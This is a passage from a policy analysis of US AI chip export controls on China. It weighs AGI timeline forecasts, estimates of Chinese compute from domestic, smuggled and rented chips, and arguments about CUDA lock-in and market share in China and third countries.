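Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of a specific year as "low" in robustness. They have more confidence in the direction of change, because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved toward earlier dates. The forecast for human-level machine intelligence in the survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033.

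One reason for the low rating is that AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. Forecasters can build a record by predicting whether a model will pass some test by next year, but skill at that may not carry over to an event with no precedent. In a study of 95 older predictions about AI, the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of amateurs, and from dates that had already proved wrong.

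Forecasts also depend on how the question defines the milestone. The same survey produced the table's dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. Some of that 69-year gap arises because full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. But a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so adoption alone seems unlikely to take seven decades, and the wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the gap.

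Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law, the expectation that chips would steadily hold more transistors, became a target that the industry planned around. A prediction of early AGI can likewise attract money and talent that bring it closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down. The AI Futures Project hopes governments will slow it down. Its forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, but the same post calls for a pause. A government that blocks chip sales to China because AGI looks close may also delay AGI there.

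Forecasters who know one another and read the same METR charts can also be wrong together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Individual forecasts can also change quickly. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had scored about 12 hours, with a statistical uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to the original prediction, although METR had introduced harder tasks by then.

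RAND concludes that governments should prepare for a range of dates. They still need rough odds, because how much they should give up to prepare for each date depends on how likely it is.

### Which date matters for chips?

Chip policy depends on when extra compute starts to give a country a decisive advantage. This could happen before AI meets any formal definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that AI could become dangerous in hacking or biology while still performing worse than people in other areas.

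The most important threshold for compute is probably the automation of AI research. Once AI can do the research, a country with twice as many chips can run roughly twice as many AI researchers. That country could gain a large lead while its models were still poor at law, management or anything else in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

AI could automate AI research without producing a runaway lead. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon do all AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. METR's findings moved Davidson strongly toward the first claim and only moderately toward the second. Progress might not accelerate that far because automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments and could end up waiting for them. Such a shortage would make a runaway lead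 less likely, but it would also mean that each chip withheld from a country set it back further.

The decisive date could also fall after AGI, if Ding is right that national power depends on how widely a country adopts AI. An AGI forecast is therefore only a proxy for the date an official wants, and it could be too early or too late.

### A range for the next four years

"Soon" here means by the end of 2030, a period that covers much of the working life of chips sold now. One could reasonably put the probability of AI that can do most economically valuable work by then anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

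The low end starts from the 6% implied by the panel's experts. It should be somewhat higher, because they answered before METR's November findings and because their definition also requires a product on sale, a moderate price and general agreement that it is AGI. The high end starts from the AI Futures Project's forecast of 35–65% by the end of 2027, which implies an even higher probability by 2030. It should be lowered to allow for a deliberate slowdown, the redacted evidence and the project's own recent surprise. Anyone who fully accepts that forecast will think 60% is too low.

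A 30% chance of AGI by 2030 is a working estimate, and 20% or 40% would be just as reasonable. It fits the Metaculus median of about 2033, which implies a chance below 50% by 2030 even for an easier test of AGI.

The chance that AGI has still not arrived by 2040 is at least as uncertain. The panel's answers imply a chance of nearly 80%. The AI Futures Project's figure would be far lower, though in August Lifland gave a 10% chance that even the automated coder would not exist before late 2070. Estimates between 15% and 75% are defensible, with the low end fitting a high chance of AGI by 2030. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 might give a 45% chance that it comes after 2040 or never, leaving 25% for the decade in between.

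## How much computing power does denial withhold, and how soon does it matter?

A 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 should influence chip policy only if export controls can affect Chinese AI by then. Refusing a license stops the next shipment but leaves China with the chips it already has, so it hinders Chinese AI only from the time the blocked chips would have been in use.

A Chinese company that receives a license needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy the chips and install them in a data center. Developing a model with them takes another 6 to 18 months, including preliminary experiments, the main training run and the later training that makes the model useful. A refusal today would therefore start to weaken Chinese models in about one to two years, or two and a half if both steps were slow. A company that wanted the chips only to run existing models would notice the loss after about 6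 to 12 months.

Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to have an effect, because a Chinese chipmaker keeps the factories it has already equipped and loses output at its next one. The company must build that factory, install the machines and spend months raising the share of chips that work. Its customers must then install the chips and train models on them. If the United States and its allies tightened equipment controls in 2025, the controls would start to hold back Chinese chip output in the late 2020s and Chinese AI models around 2030. Controls on fast memory and chip-design software probably take effect somewhere in between.

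The record roughly fits this estimate. Since 2019 China has been unable to buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. By about 2023 the lack of them was clearly holding back SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

New equipment controls would therefore come too late to matter in most scenarios where AGI arrives by 2030. Denying chips could still matter in many of those scenarios, though it would make little difference if AGI arrives in 2027. The older equipment controls already limit what China can make, and they will probably continue to do so into the 2030s, because China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines before then.

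### How quickly chips age

If a country's installed compute doubles every year, its 2026 stock will be a quarter of its 2028 stock but only 1/512, or about 0.2%, of its 2035 stock.

Compute has been growing faster than that. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to a newer Epoch AI figure, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so 2.5-fold is probably the better guide to the next few years.

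| Yearly growth of the stock | 2026 compute as a share of the 2028 stock | As a share of the 2035 stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 25% | 0.2% |
| 2.5-fold | 16% | 0.03% |
| 3.3-fold | 9% | 0.002% |
| 2.5-fold until 2030, then 1.5-fold | 16% | 0.3% |

Nine years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply the world's compute almost 4,000 times, which factories and power plants probably could not support. Even with the slower growth in the last row, the 2026 chips end up as only a third of one percent of the total.

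These growth rates cover the whole world. Under denial, China's stock may grow more slowly. A shipment would then remain a large share of that stock for longer, even as the shipment shrank relative to the American stock.

The calculation also counts only the hardware, but the income and trained models that the hardware produces will outlast it. So will experience, because engineers who have kept a 100,000-chip cluster running have learned much of what they need to run a bigger one. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 can ignore the 2026 chips themselves but may still need to consider what China gained by using them.

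### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed at a standard kind of arithmetic by that of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. The unit works better for training models than for running them, because running them also depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, counts as about 15% of an H100 but may be better for running a model.

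In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in December 2025, McGuire projected how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia would produce. McGuire multiplied the chip performance promised in each company's public plans by estimates of how many chips it would make. In the middle case, Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The aggressive case doubled these numbers. For Nvidia, McGuire assumed 4.5 million chips in 2025 and growth of 50% a year. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This percentage would fall even as Huawei's chip output rose fivefold, because Nvidia's chips would improve much faster.

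Newer figures for 2026 are close to the aggressive case. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated in September that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia roughly 6 million. Huawei's newest chip is about one-seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as an H100. With a quarter as many chips, each a seventh as fast, Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei plans to catch up by making bigger chips, using less precise arithmetic and eventually stacking circuits in layers. But its stacked AI chips are due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until then.

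The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the ratio lower still. It estimates, in figures cited by the Hudson Institute, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, about 1–2% of the United States' 6.89 million. The ratio may be lower partly because American companies other than Nvidia also design AI chips. McGuire calculated that Google's chips alone added about a third to Nvidia's total in 2025.

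Estimates of how many chips Huawei made in 2025 differ about fourfold. The US Commerce Department said about 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 805,000. Much of Huawei's output relied on a stockpile of more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, which TSMC had made and which reached Huawei in violation of export controls. Without that stockpile, Huawei would have shipped far fewer chips.

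Fast memory is a second bottleneck, because the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. McGuire cites another SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could have had as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but enough memory for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The Chinese company CXMT is preparing to make more of this memory, so the shortage may ease in 2027 and 2028.

Most of these uncertainties hardly affect the conclusion. If Huawei made twice as many chips in 2026 as Somala and Bye expect, it would still produce only about 8% as much compute as Nvidia. Its chips also tend to perform below their specifications. Engineers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, found that the Ascend 910C achieved about 60% of an H100's performance, although its specifications imply nearly 80%.

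### How much compute China has

In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total stock of AI chips available to Chinese companies, rather than one year's output. It used company filings, press reports and simulations to fill in what nobody reports. The estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

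| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated demand, based on the compute China would need to train and run its known models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk trusts the number only to within a factor of ten.

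On these figures, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents were physically in China. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That would be about 14 million H100-equivalents, nearly eight times the amount in China.

Estimates made later in the year tend to show a wider gap. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) projected that China would own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage at 9 to 1. These estimates may measure different things, but the gap should be widening anyway, because American companies are adding chips much faster than Chinese companies are.

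China's chips may also be more scattered. Huawei has a large data center of Ascend chips in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Training one very large model is easiest with all the chips in one place, so the gap between the biggest sites can matter more than the gap between national totals.

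### Smuggled chips

Smuggling probably supplies a large part of the compute in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had entered the country illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute there.

Epoch AI reached that figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips in court cases and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised the total to about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each sells, which gave about 700,000. The estimates rely on some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

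The first method's estimate depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of it, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The estimate also depends on a few big cases. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, accounts for more than a third of the alleged total. When Nvidia audited the company, it could not find 50,000 chips, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Nvidia has since said that it found substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

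Other evidence suggests Epoch AI's estimate may be too low. Grunewald also cites press reports that a single network of deals moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the 157,000 on Epoch AI's entire list, though some chips may appear in both.

In November 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gave a higher figure for the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China: more than 1.5 gigawatts, not counting the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own model of where AI chips are made and go. For years the firm has seen more chips leave the countries that produce them than it can find in data centers outside China. Much of its data is private, so outsiders cannot check the total.

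The number of chips a gigawatt represents depends on the chip model and on whether the figure includes cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* equated 1.5 gigawatts with as many as 1.5 million chips. Amazon's New Carlisle data center draws about 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be nearly 1 million H100-equivalents. The total could be twice that if many of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, which do more work per watt.

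In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supported the claim with public trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. If a Malaysian company buys a Taiwanese server and sends it on to China, Taiwan counts a sale to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

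The mismatch therefore shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, which can be legal. The customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the machines hold AI chips because those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. The average price rose sharply in 2026. A high price is good evidence that a server holds AI chips, but it doesn't show whether those chips are banned or were sold under license.

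Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. In the largest smuggling case on Epoch AI's list, buyers paid $2.5 billion for about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $11 billion would buy about 620,000. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 through 2025 gives about 1.3 million, which fits the 1.5-gigawatt claim. The match is rough, because some of the $11 billion may have paid for legal machines and the statistics don't cover other routes. Nanos and colleagues think the largest source is re-exports from the United States.

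Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* makes a narrower comparison and finds less. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the same price, well within Epoch AI's estimate for those two years, which covers every route.

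A reasonable range for everything smuggled by the end of 2026 is 0.7 to 2 million H100-equivalents.

### Rented chips

Trade statistics also cannot show who uses a chip after it is installed. A data center's location does not show this either, because many customers access chips through the cloud, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes.

ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million rented H100-equivalents comes mainly from known projects in Southeast Asia, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. None of the four large American cloud companies it asked would disclose how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. King calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by more than 60%. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian outlet ServerNews, also puts the rented total for 2026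 at about 1 million and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

That forecast dates from October, before BIS announced its rule against remote access. Nanos and colleagues report that since then, data center operators with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put loans for such projects on hold. In CFR's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, senior fellow Jessica Brandt argued that if Washington wanted revenue from China, it should rent out chips instead of selling them, because it can cut off rented compute.

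ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use chips rented overseas for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. This is unconvincing because the chips need fast connections only to one another, and engineers can direct them from another continent. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

### How much denial withholds in a year

Denial withholds the difference between the compute China would gain if American firms could sell freely and the compute it gains anyway. A rough estimate is possible for 2026.

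Open sales might send China between 3 million and 4.7 million H100-equivalents a year. The lower figure comes from a case McGuire considered, in which 3 million H200s went to China in 2026. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. The higher figure assumes that China would get a quarter of Nvidia's output, because it provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Somala and Bye's figures imply that Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 19 million H100s this year.

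China's own companies will make about 1 million H100-equivalents, most of them at Huawei. Smuggling probably brings in about 0.5 million more, close to Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The figure for newly rented compute is a guess, which assumes that China began renting half of its 1 million rented H100-equivalents this year. The table also assumes that Chinese companies would stop smuggling and renting if they could buy chips freely.

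| Compute China gains in 2026 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Denial, with present leaks | Open sales, lower | Open sales, higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| American chips bought legally | Almost none | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| American chips smuggled | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| American chips newly rented | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

Denial would then withhold 2 to 3.7 million H100-equivalents a year, between half and two-thirds of what China could add without the controls. If the leaks are twice as large as the table assumes, the share falls to between a quarter and a half. If Washington stopped smuggling and renting, the share would rise to about four-fifths. The calculation leaves out any effect of American sales on China's own chipmaking.

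The higher figure for open sales may be too high. At the prices in Epoch AI's largest case, 4.7 million H100-equivalents would cost about $83 billion. When McGuire wrote, Chinese cloud companies were investing only one-seventh as much in data centers as American ones, though McGuire attributes this mainly to a lack of chips for them to buy.

Beijing's choices matter as much as Washington's. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) cites an estimate that the new American policy would let China buy just under 1 million H200s. By November, according to Grunewald, only about 40,000 had arrived. If Beijing kept discouraging purchases whatever Washington offered, American denial would withhold almost nothing. McGuire considers China's earlier refusal of the H20 a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Chinese companies, at least, seem to want better chips,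 since the Blackwell B200 was the most sought-after model on the gray market in 2025.

Sales to China would also leave fewer chips for everyone else, because Nvidia can barely meet American demand. Under denial, the world outside China gains about nine times as much new compute as China does, counting only the chips in the table and the rest of Nvidia's output. Under open sales, it would gain only 2.5 to 4 times as much.

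The withheld compute also amounts to a delay. If China's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and denial always removes half of it, China reaches any given total about nine months late. If denial removes two-thirds, the delay is about 14 months. Algorithms and data also limit AI progress, so Chinese models might fall behind by less than this. Larger leaks could shrink the compute delay to four months. Ending both smuggling and renting would extend it to between 18 and 23 months, within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by 2028.

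## Does selling chips win lasting market share or slow China's own chipmaking?

Denying China chips might delay Chinese AI by roughly nine to 14 months, but supporters of sales argue that the United States loses more than it gains. They claim that developers who build on American chips become locked in to American software, so a sale today leads to more sales for years. They also claim that denial protects Chinese chipmakers from competition, giving them customers and money that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

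Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, used the lock-in claim to defend sales of the H200. They argued that a chip two generations old would bring in revenue and encourage Chinese companies to build their AI on American technology, according to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of Chinese commentary for the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. In a podcast interview described in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China is ‘nanoseconds behind’ the US in chipmaking*, Huang argued more broadly that Washington should stop closing off the Chinese market, where Nvidia once had a 95% share, because selling there would spread American technology and influence.

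Nvidia would profit from the policy, but Huang's claims could still be right. However, his description of the gap as "nanoseconds" is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's estimate that Huawei is about four years behind.

### How CUDA keeps customers

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. It includes a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines for the arithmetic that AI needs. Most developers seldom touch CUDA directly and instead use more general tools that call Nvidia's routines. Engineers who want the best performance from a large cluster write their own low-level programs for it. Huawei's chips use a separate platform called CANN.

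A company that moves from Nvidia to Huawei therefore has to replace its low-level programs, check that its models still work correctly, and accept slower or failed runs while its engineers learn the new system. Aaron Ginn, a co-founder of the AI company Hydra Host, considers CUDA far more important than the chips and hard for Chinese competitors to copy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress* (2025) reports that Nvidia promoted Ginn's article in August 2025, adding that "America's full-stack platform must remain the global standard".

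Much of the cost of switching is the same however many chips a company buys, so it matters least to the biggest buyers. Suppose switching would take 200 engineers one year, at $250,000 each. That $50 million would ruin a startup that spends $20 million on chips, but it is only 5% of a $1 billion chip budget. Google, which designs its own chips, has shown that a large company can do without CUDA. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are all investing in their own chips, and Tencent says it has fully adapted its infrastructure to Chinese ones.

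Switching chips will probably get easier as AI improves. Moving a program from one chip to another is the kind of work AI does best, because a computer can check that the old and new versions give the same answers and measure which is faster. CUDA might therefore be least effective at keeping customers just as AGI approaches.

Denial has also done less to separate Chinese developers from CUDA than the lock-in claim implies. About two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese companies comes from foreign chips, according to ChinaTalk's figures. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate in December that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. A lab that trains on smuggled Nvidia chips still writes its software for them.

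### Would Beijing build its own chips anyway?

Defenders of denial reply that Beijing will build up Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington does. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips. Miller argues in AI Frontiers that without controls, Beijing would probably have put even more public money into SMIC, which would have become a far larger producer of advanced AI chips than Samsung or Intel. Western firms would then have invested less because they would have expected SMIC to drive down profits.

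Something like this happened with simpler chips, for which China could freely buy the chipmaking machines. Chinese capacity grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half the global total, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, even though foreign chips were available throughout. But CSIS adds that Chinese buyers choose domestic chips partly as insurance against future controls, so American policy contributed to this growth too.

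Miller's scenario mainly supports withholding chipmaking equipment. Washington could do that and still sell Nvidia's processors to Alibaba, as Thompson proposes. Whether those sales would slow Chinese chipmakers depends on how many processors Beijing would let Alibaba buy.

### China's debate over the H200

After Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, Chinese commentators argued over whether to buy the chips. Supporters pointed out that Chinese firms have plenty of engineers and uses for AI but too little compute. Without better chips, these firms train models more slowly and can serve fewer customers. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted H200s.

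Wang and Delach found four objections in state media and in commentary close to policymakers:

- **Dependency.** Washington could stop supplies again, as it had with the weaker H20 in April 2025, and leave companies with systems they could not expand.
- **Crowding out.** Chinese chipmakers need customers and practical experience now, and Nvidia would take both.
- **Security.** Foreign chips might contain hidden means of spying on users or shutting systems down. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about this in July 2025, and Nvidia denied it.
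- **Software lock-in.** Developers who wrote their next generation of programs for CUDA would find it more expensive to move to Huawei later.

Two of these objections are Huang's and Sacks's arguments seen from China's side. Chinese officials take seriously the idea that American sales create dependence and weaken domestic chipmakers, which is some evidence that it is true. But the plan is unlikely to work for the same reason, since China is harder to make dependent when its government is watching for it.

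By early 2026, Beijing had authorized Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200 chips, and it was considering requiring buyers to purchase a quota of Chinese chips with every order. This would let China relieve its chip shortage with American chips while guaranteeing sales for Huawei.

The companies bought far fewer chips than Beijing had authorized. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper line, which includes the H200, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $34,000 each, the price of Nvidia's flagship in 2022, that would be about 70,000 chips. This is more than the 40,000 that Grunewald reported, but less than a fifth of what Beijing had authorized. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips.

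This was a weak test of what open sales would do, because Washington offered an older chip on restrictive terms. Beijing might allow far more purchases of Blackwells, which buyers on the gray market prefer. But lock-in also requires customers to believe that supplies will continue. After what happened with the H20 and the H200, a Chinese company would be reckless to rely on Nvidia alone, even if Washington let Nvidia sell its best chips in China.

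### Did earlier controls make Chinese firms more innovative?

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how Chinese firms responded to a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. It compares goods the rule covered with goods it narrowly left out. Affected firms imported much less of the restricted goods, and their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1%, their patenting by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Patents rose most in technologies related to the restricted goods, as one would expect if firms were trying to replace them.

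Chen, in *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*, describes a Chinese study of nearly 1,000 companies between 2010 and 2020. It found that R&D investment rose by a similar amount, 52.9%, in the sectors that American sanctions affected. It also found that innovation became significantly more expensive, so part of the extra spending may have gone on reinventing what the companies could previously have bought.

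The Entity List is a US register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. Some evidence shows that listed Chinese firms produce fewer and worse patents. Other evidence shows that listed firms, their competitors and their Chinese suppliers all patent more and spend more on R&D. The difference could matter for chips, because a control can hurt Huawei while helping the Chinese companies that sell it parts.

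*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in fields covered by American restrictions with those in other fields. Applications in China by American inventors and companies fell by 12% to 40%, while Chinese domestic applications did not fall significantly. This suggests that the restrictions reduced American technology's presence in China without making Chinese companies less inventive.

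Together, these results make it likely that denial increases Chinese efforts to replace American technology, but they are much weaker evidence of how many good AI chips those efforts will produce. A firm can double its patents and still lack an EUV machine, and the goods covered by the 2007 rule were probably easier to replace than an advanced chip factory. The studies also measure what happens when sales stop, not whether Chinese firms would cut their R&D again if sales resumed. After several years of interruptions, the firms probably wouldn't cut it by much.

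A May 2026 CSIS assessment, cited in Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, found that Beijing increased its support for domestic chipmakers after every tightening of the export controls. Beijing was already spending heavily, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the increase the controls caused.

### Huawei has more customers than chips

A protected market mainly helps a company that lacks customers. In September 2026, Huawei could not make enough AI chips to meet demand, and it had recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing scarce components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Nvidia had been selling freely in China, Huawei would probably still have sold every chip it made, but at a lower price. Huawei's output depends on chipmaking machines and fast memory, which Washington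 restricts separately from chip sales.

Denial still helps Huawei. It lets Huawei charge higher prices, which bring in money for research and new production, although Beijing is already subsidizing the chip industry by as much as $70 billion. Huawei also benefits when engineers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to find and work around faults in its software, because subsidies cannot easily replace that experience. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, although it and other leading Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia chips.

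TrendForce, a market research firm that CSIS cites, expects Chinese companies to supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Nvidia once had 95% of that market, and American controls surely caused much of the change. But Huawei's share has grown partly because the market lost its main supplier, and a larger share of a market short of chips is a smaller gain than the percentage suggests.

The claim that export controls give Huawei a protected market would be stronger if Huawei could make as many chips as China wanted. Each Nvidia chip sold in China might then take a sale from Huawei and slow its growth. But by then Beijing would have little need for American chips and strong reasons to keep them out.

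### What have third countries bought?

The lock-in claim is more likely to hold in countries that are not trying to replace American chips with their own. But Washington's program for promoting AI exports is still too new to provide much evidence. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that the program had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as officials expected, and that officials worried they had too few staff. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies whose export applications will get priority, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) The groups could not apply for help with specific deals until November 30, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (Sina, 2026).

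Even when deals follow, some would have happened without the program. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the program could become a way of approving sales that companies would have pursued anyway. To judge whether it won market share, we would need to know which buyers would otherwise have chosen Huawei or bought nothing.

The Gulf deals are larger and further along, but officials have authorized many more chips than customers have put to use. Under a November 2026 agreement, Washington will allow up to 300,000 advanced chips into Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). American companies will operate 200,000 of them, and Qatar's national AI company may buy the rest.

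The United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for chips. The first 200 megawatts (4%) of its planned 5-gigawatt campus were due to start operating in 2026. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the country in March, and officials have since considered spreading the rest of the campus over several sites and putting parts of it underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In July, Washington let the UAE's leading AI company, G42, buy chips freely for at least nine months, ServerNews reports.

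The UAE turned away from Chinese AI, as supporters of diffusion want, but it did so as a condition of getting the chips, before it had enough of them to be locked in. This is better evidence for bargaining than for selling widely with few conditions.

### Can Huawei take the customers America refuses?

Malaysia may become the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. In September 2026 it was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million but had signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). The US had warned in 2025 that using this chip anywhere in the world could violate American rules.

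Malaysia wants more control over national data, and its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said the country does not want only to consume technology developed abroad. Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, reports that Huawei is also competing to build a data center for the Egyptian government, and that American officials have been working on a rival bid. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reports that the company is considering Latin America as well.

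Huawei's chip shortage limits these exports but does not rule them out. If Malaysia spent its whole budget on chips at $10,000 each, it would get about 50,000, or roughly 3% of the 1.5 million that Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing could easily divert that many to win a prominent customer, but supplying several countries on the scale of the Gulf deals would leave Chinese companies much shorter of chips.

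A country that buys chips from Huawei can keep buying them from Nvidia. Running a finished model requires less specialized software than training one, and DeepSeek already divides its work between the two companies' chips. Malaysia could keep government data on Huawei machines while private data centers there used Nvidia's. Washington therefore cannot assume that one contract with either company will keep the other out of a country.

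### When every chip already has a buyer

Wraight (2026) reports in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* that Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for its current quarter, up from $115.8 billion in the last one. The forecast includes no sales to Chinese data centers. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, gaining market share in China means selling fewer chips to other customers.

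Selling to China would then compete with selling to third countries. If Qatar's 300,000 chips were all Nvidia B300s, they would equal about 1 million H100s. Open sales might send China at least 3 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly three times what Qatar may receive over its whole agreement. Those sales could also free some of Huawei's chips for Malaysia or Egypt, so the United States might gain market share in China and lose it elsewhere. Each chip sold to China would probably displace less than one chip sold to other countries, since Nvidia's older and newer chips do not use exactly the same production lines.

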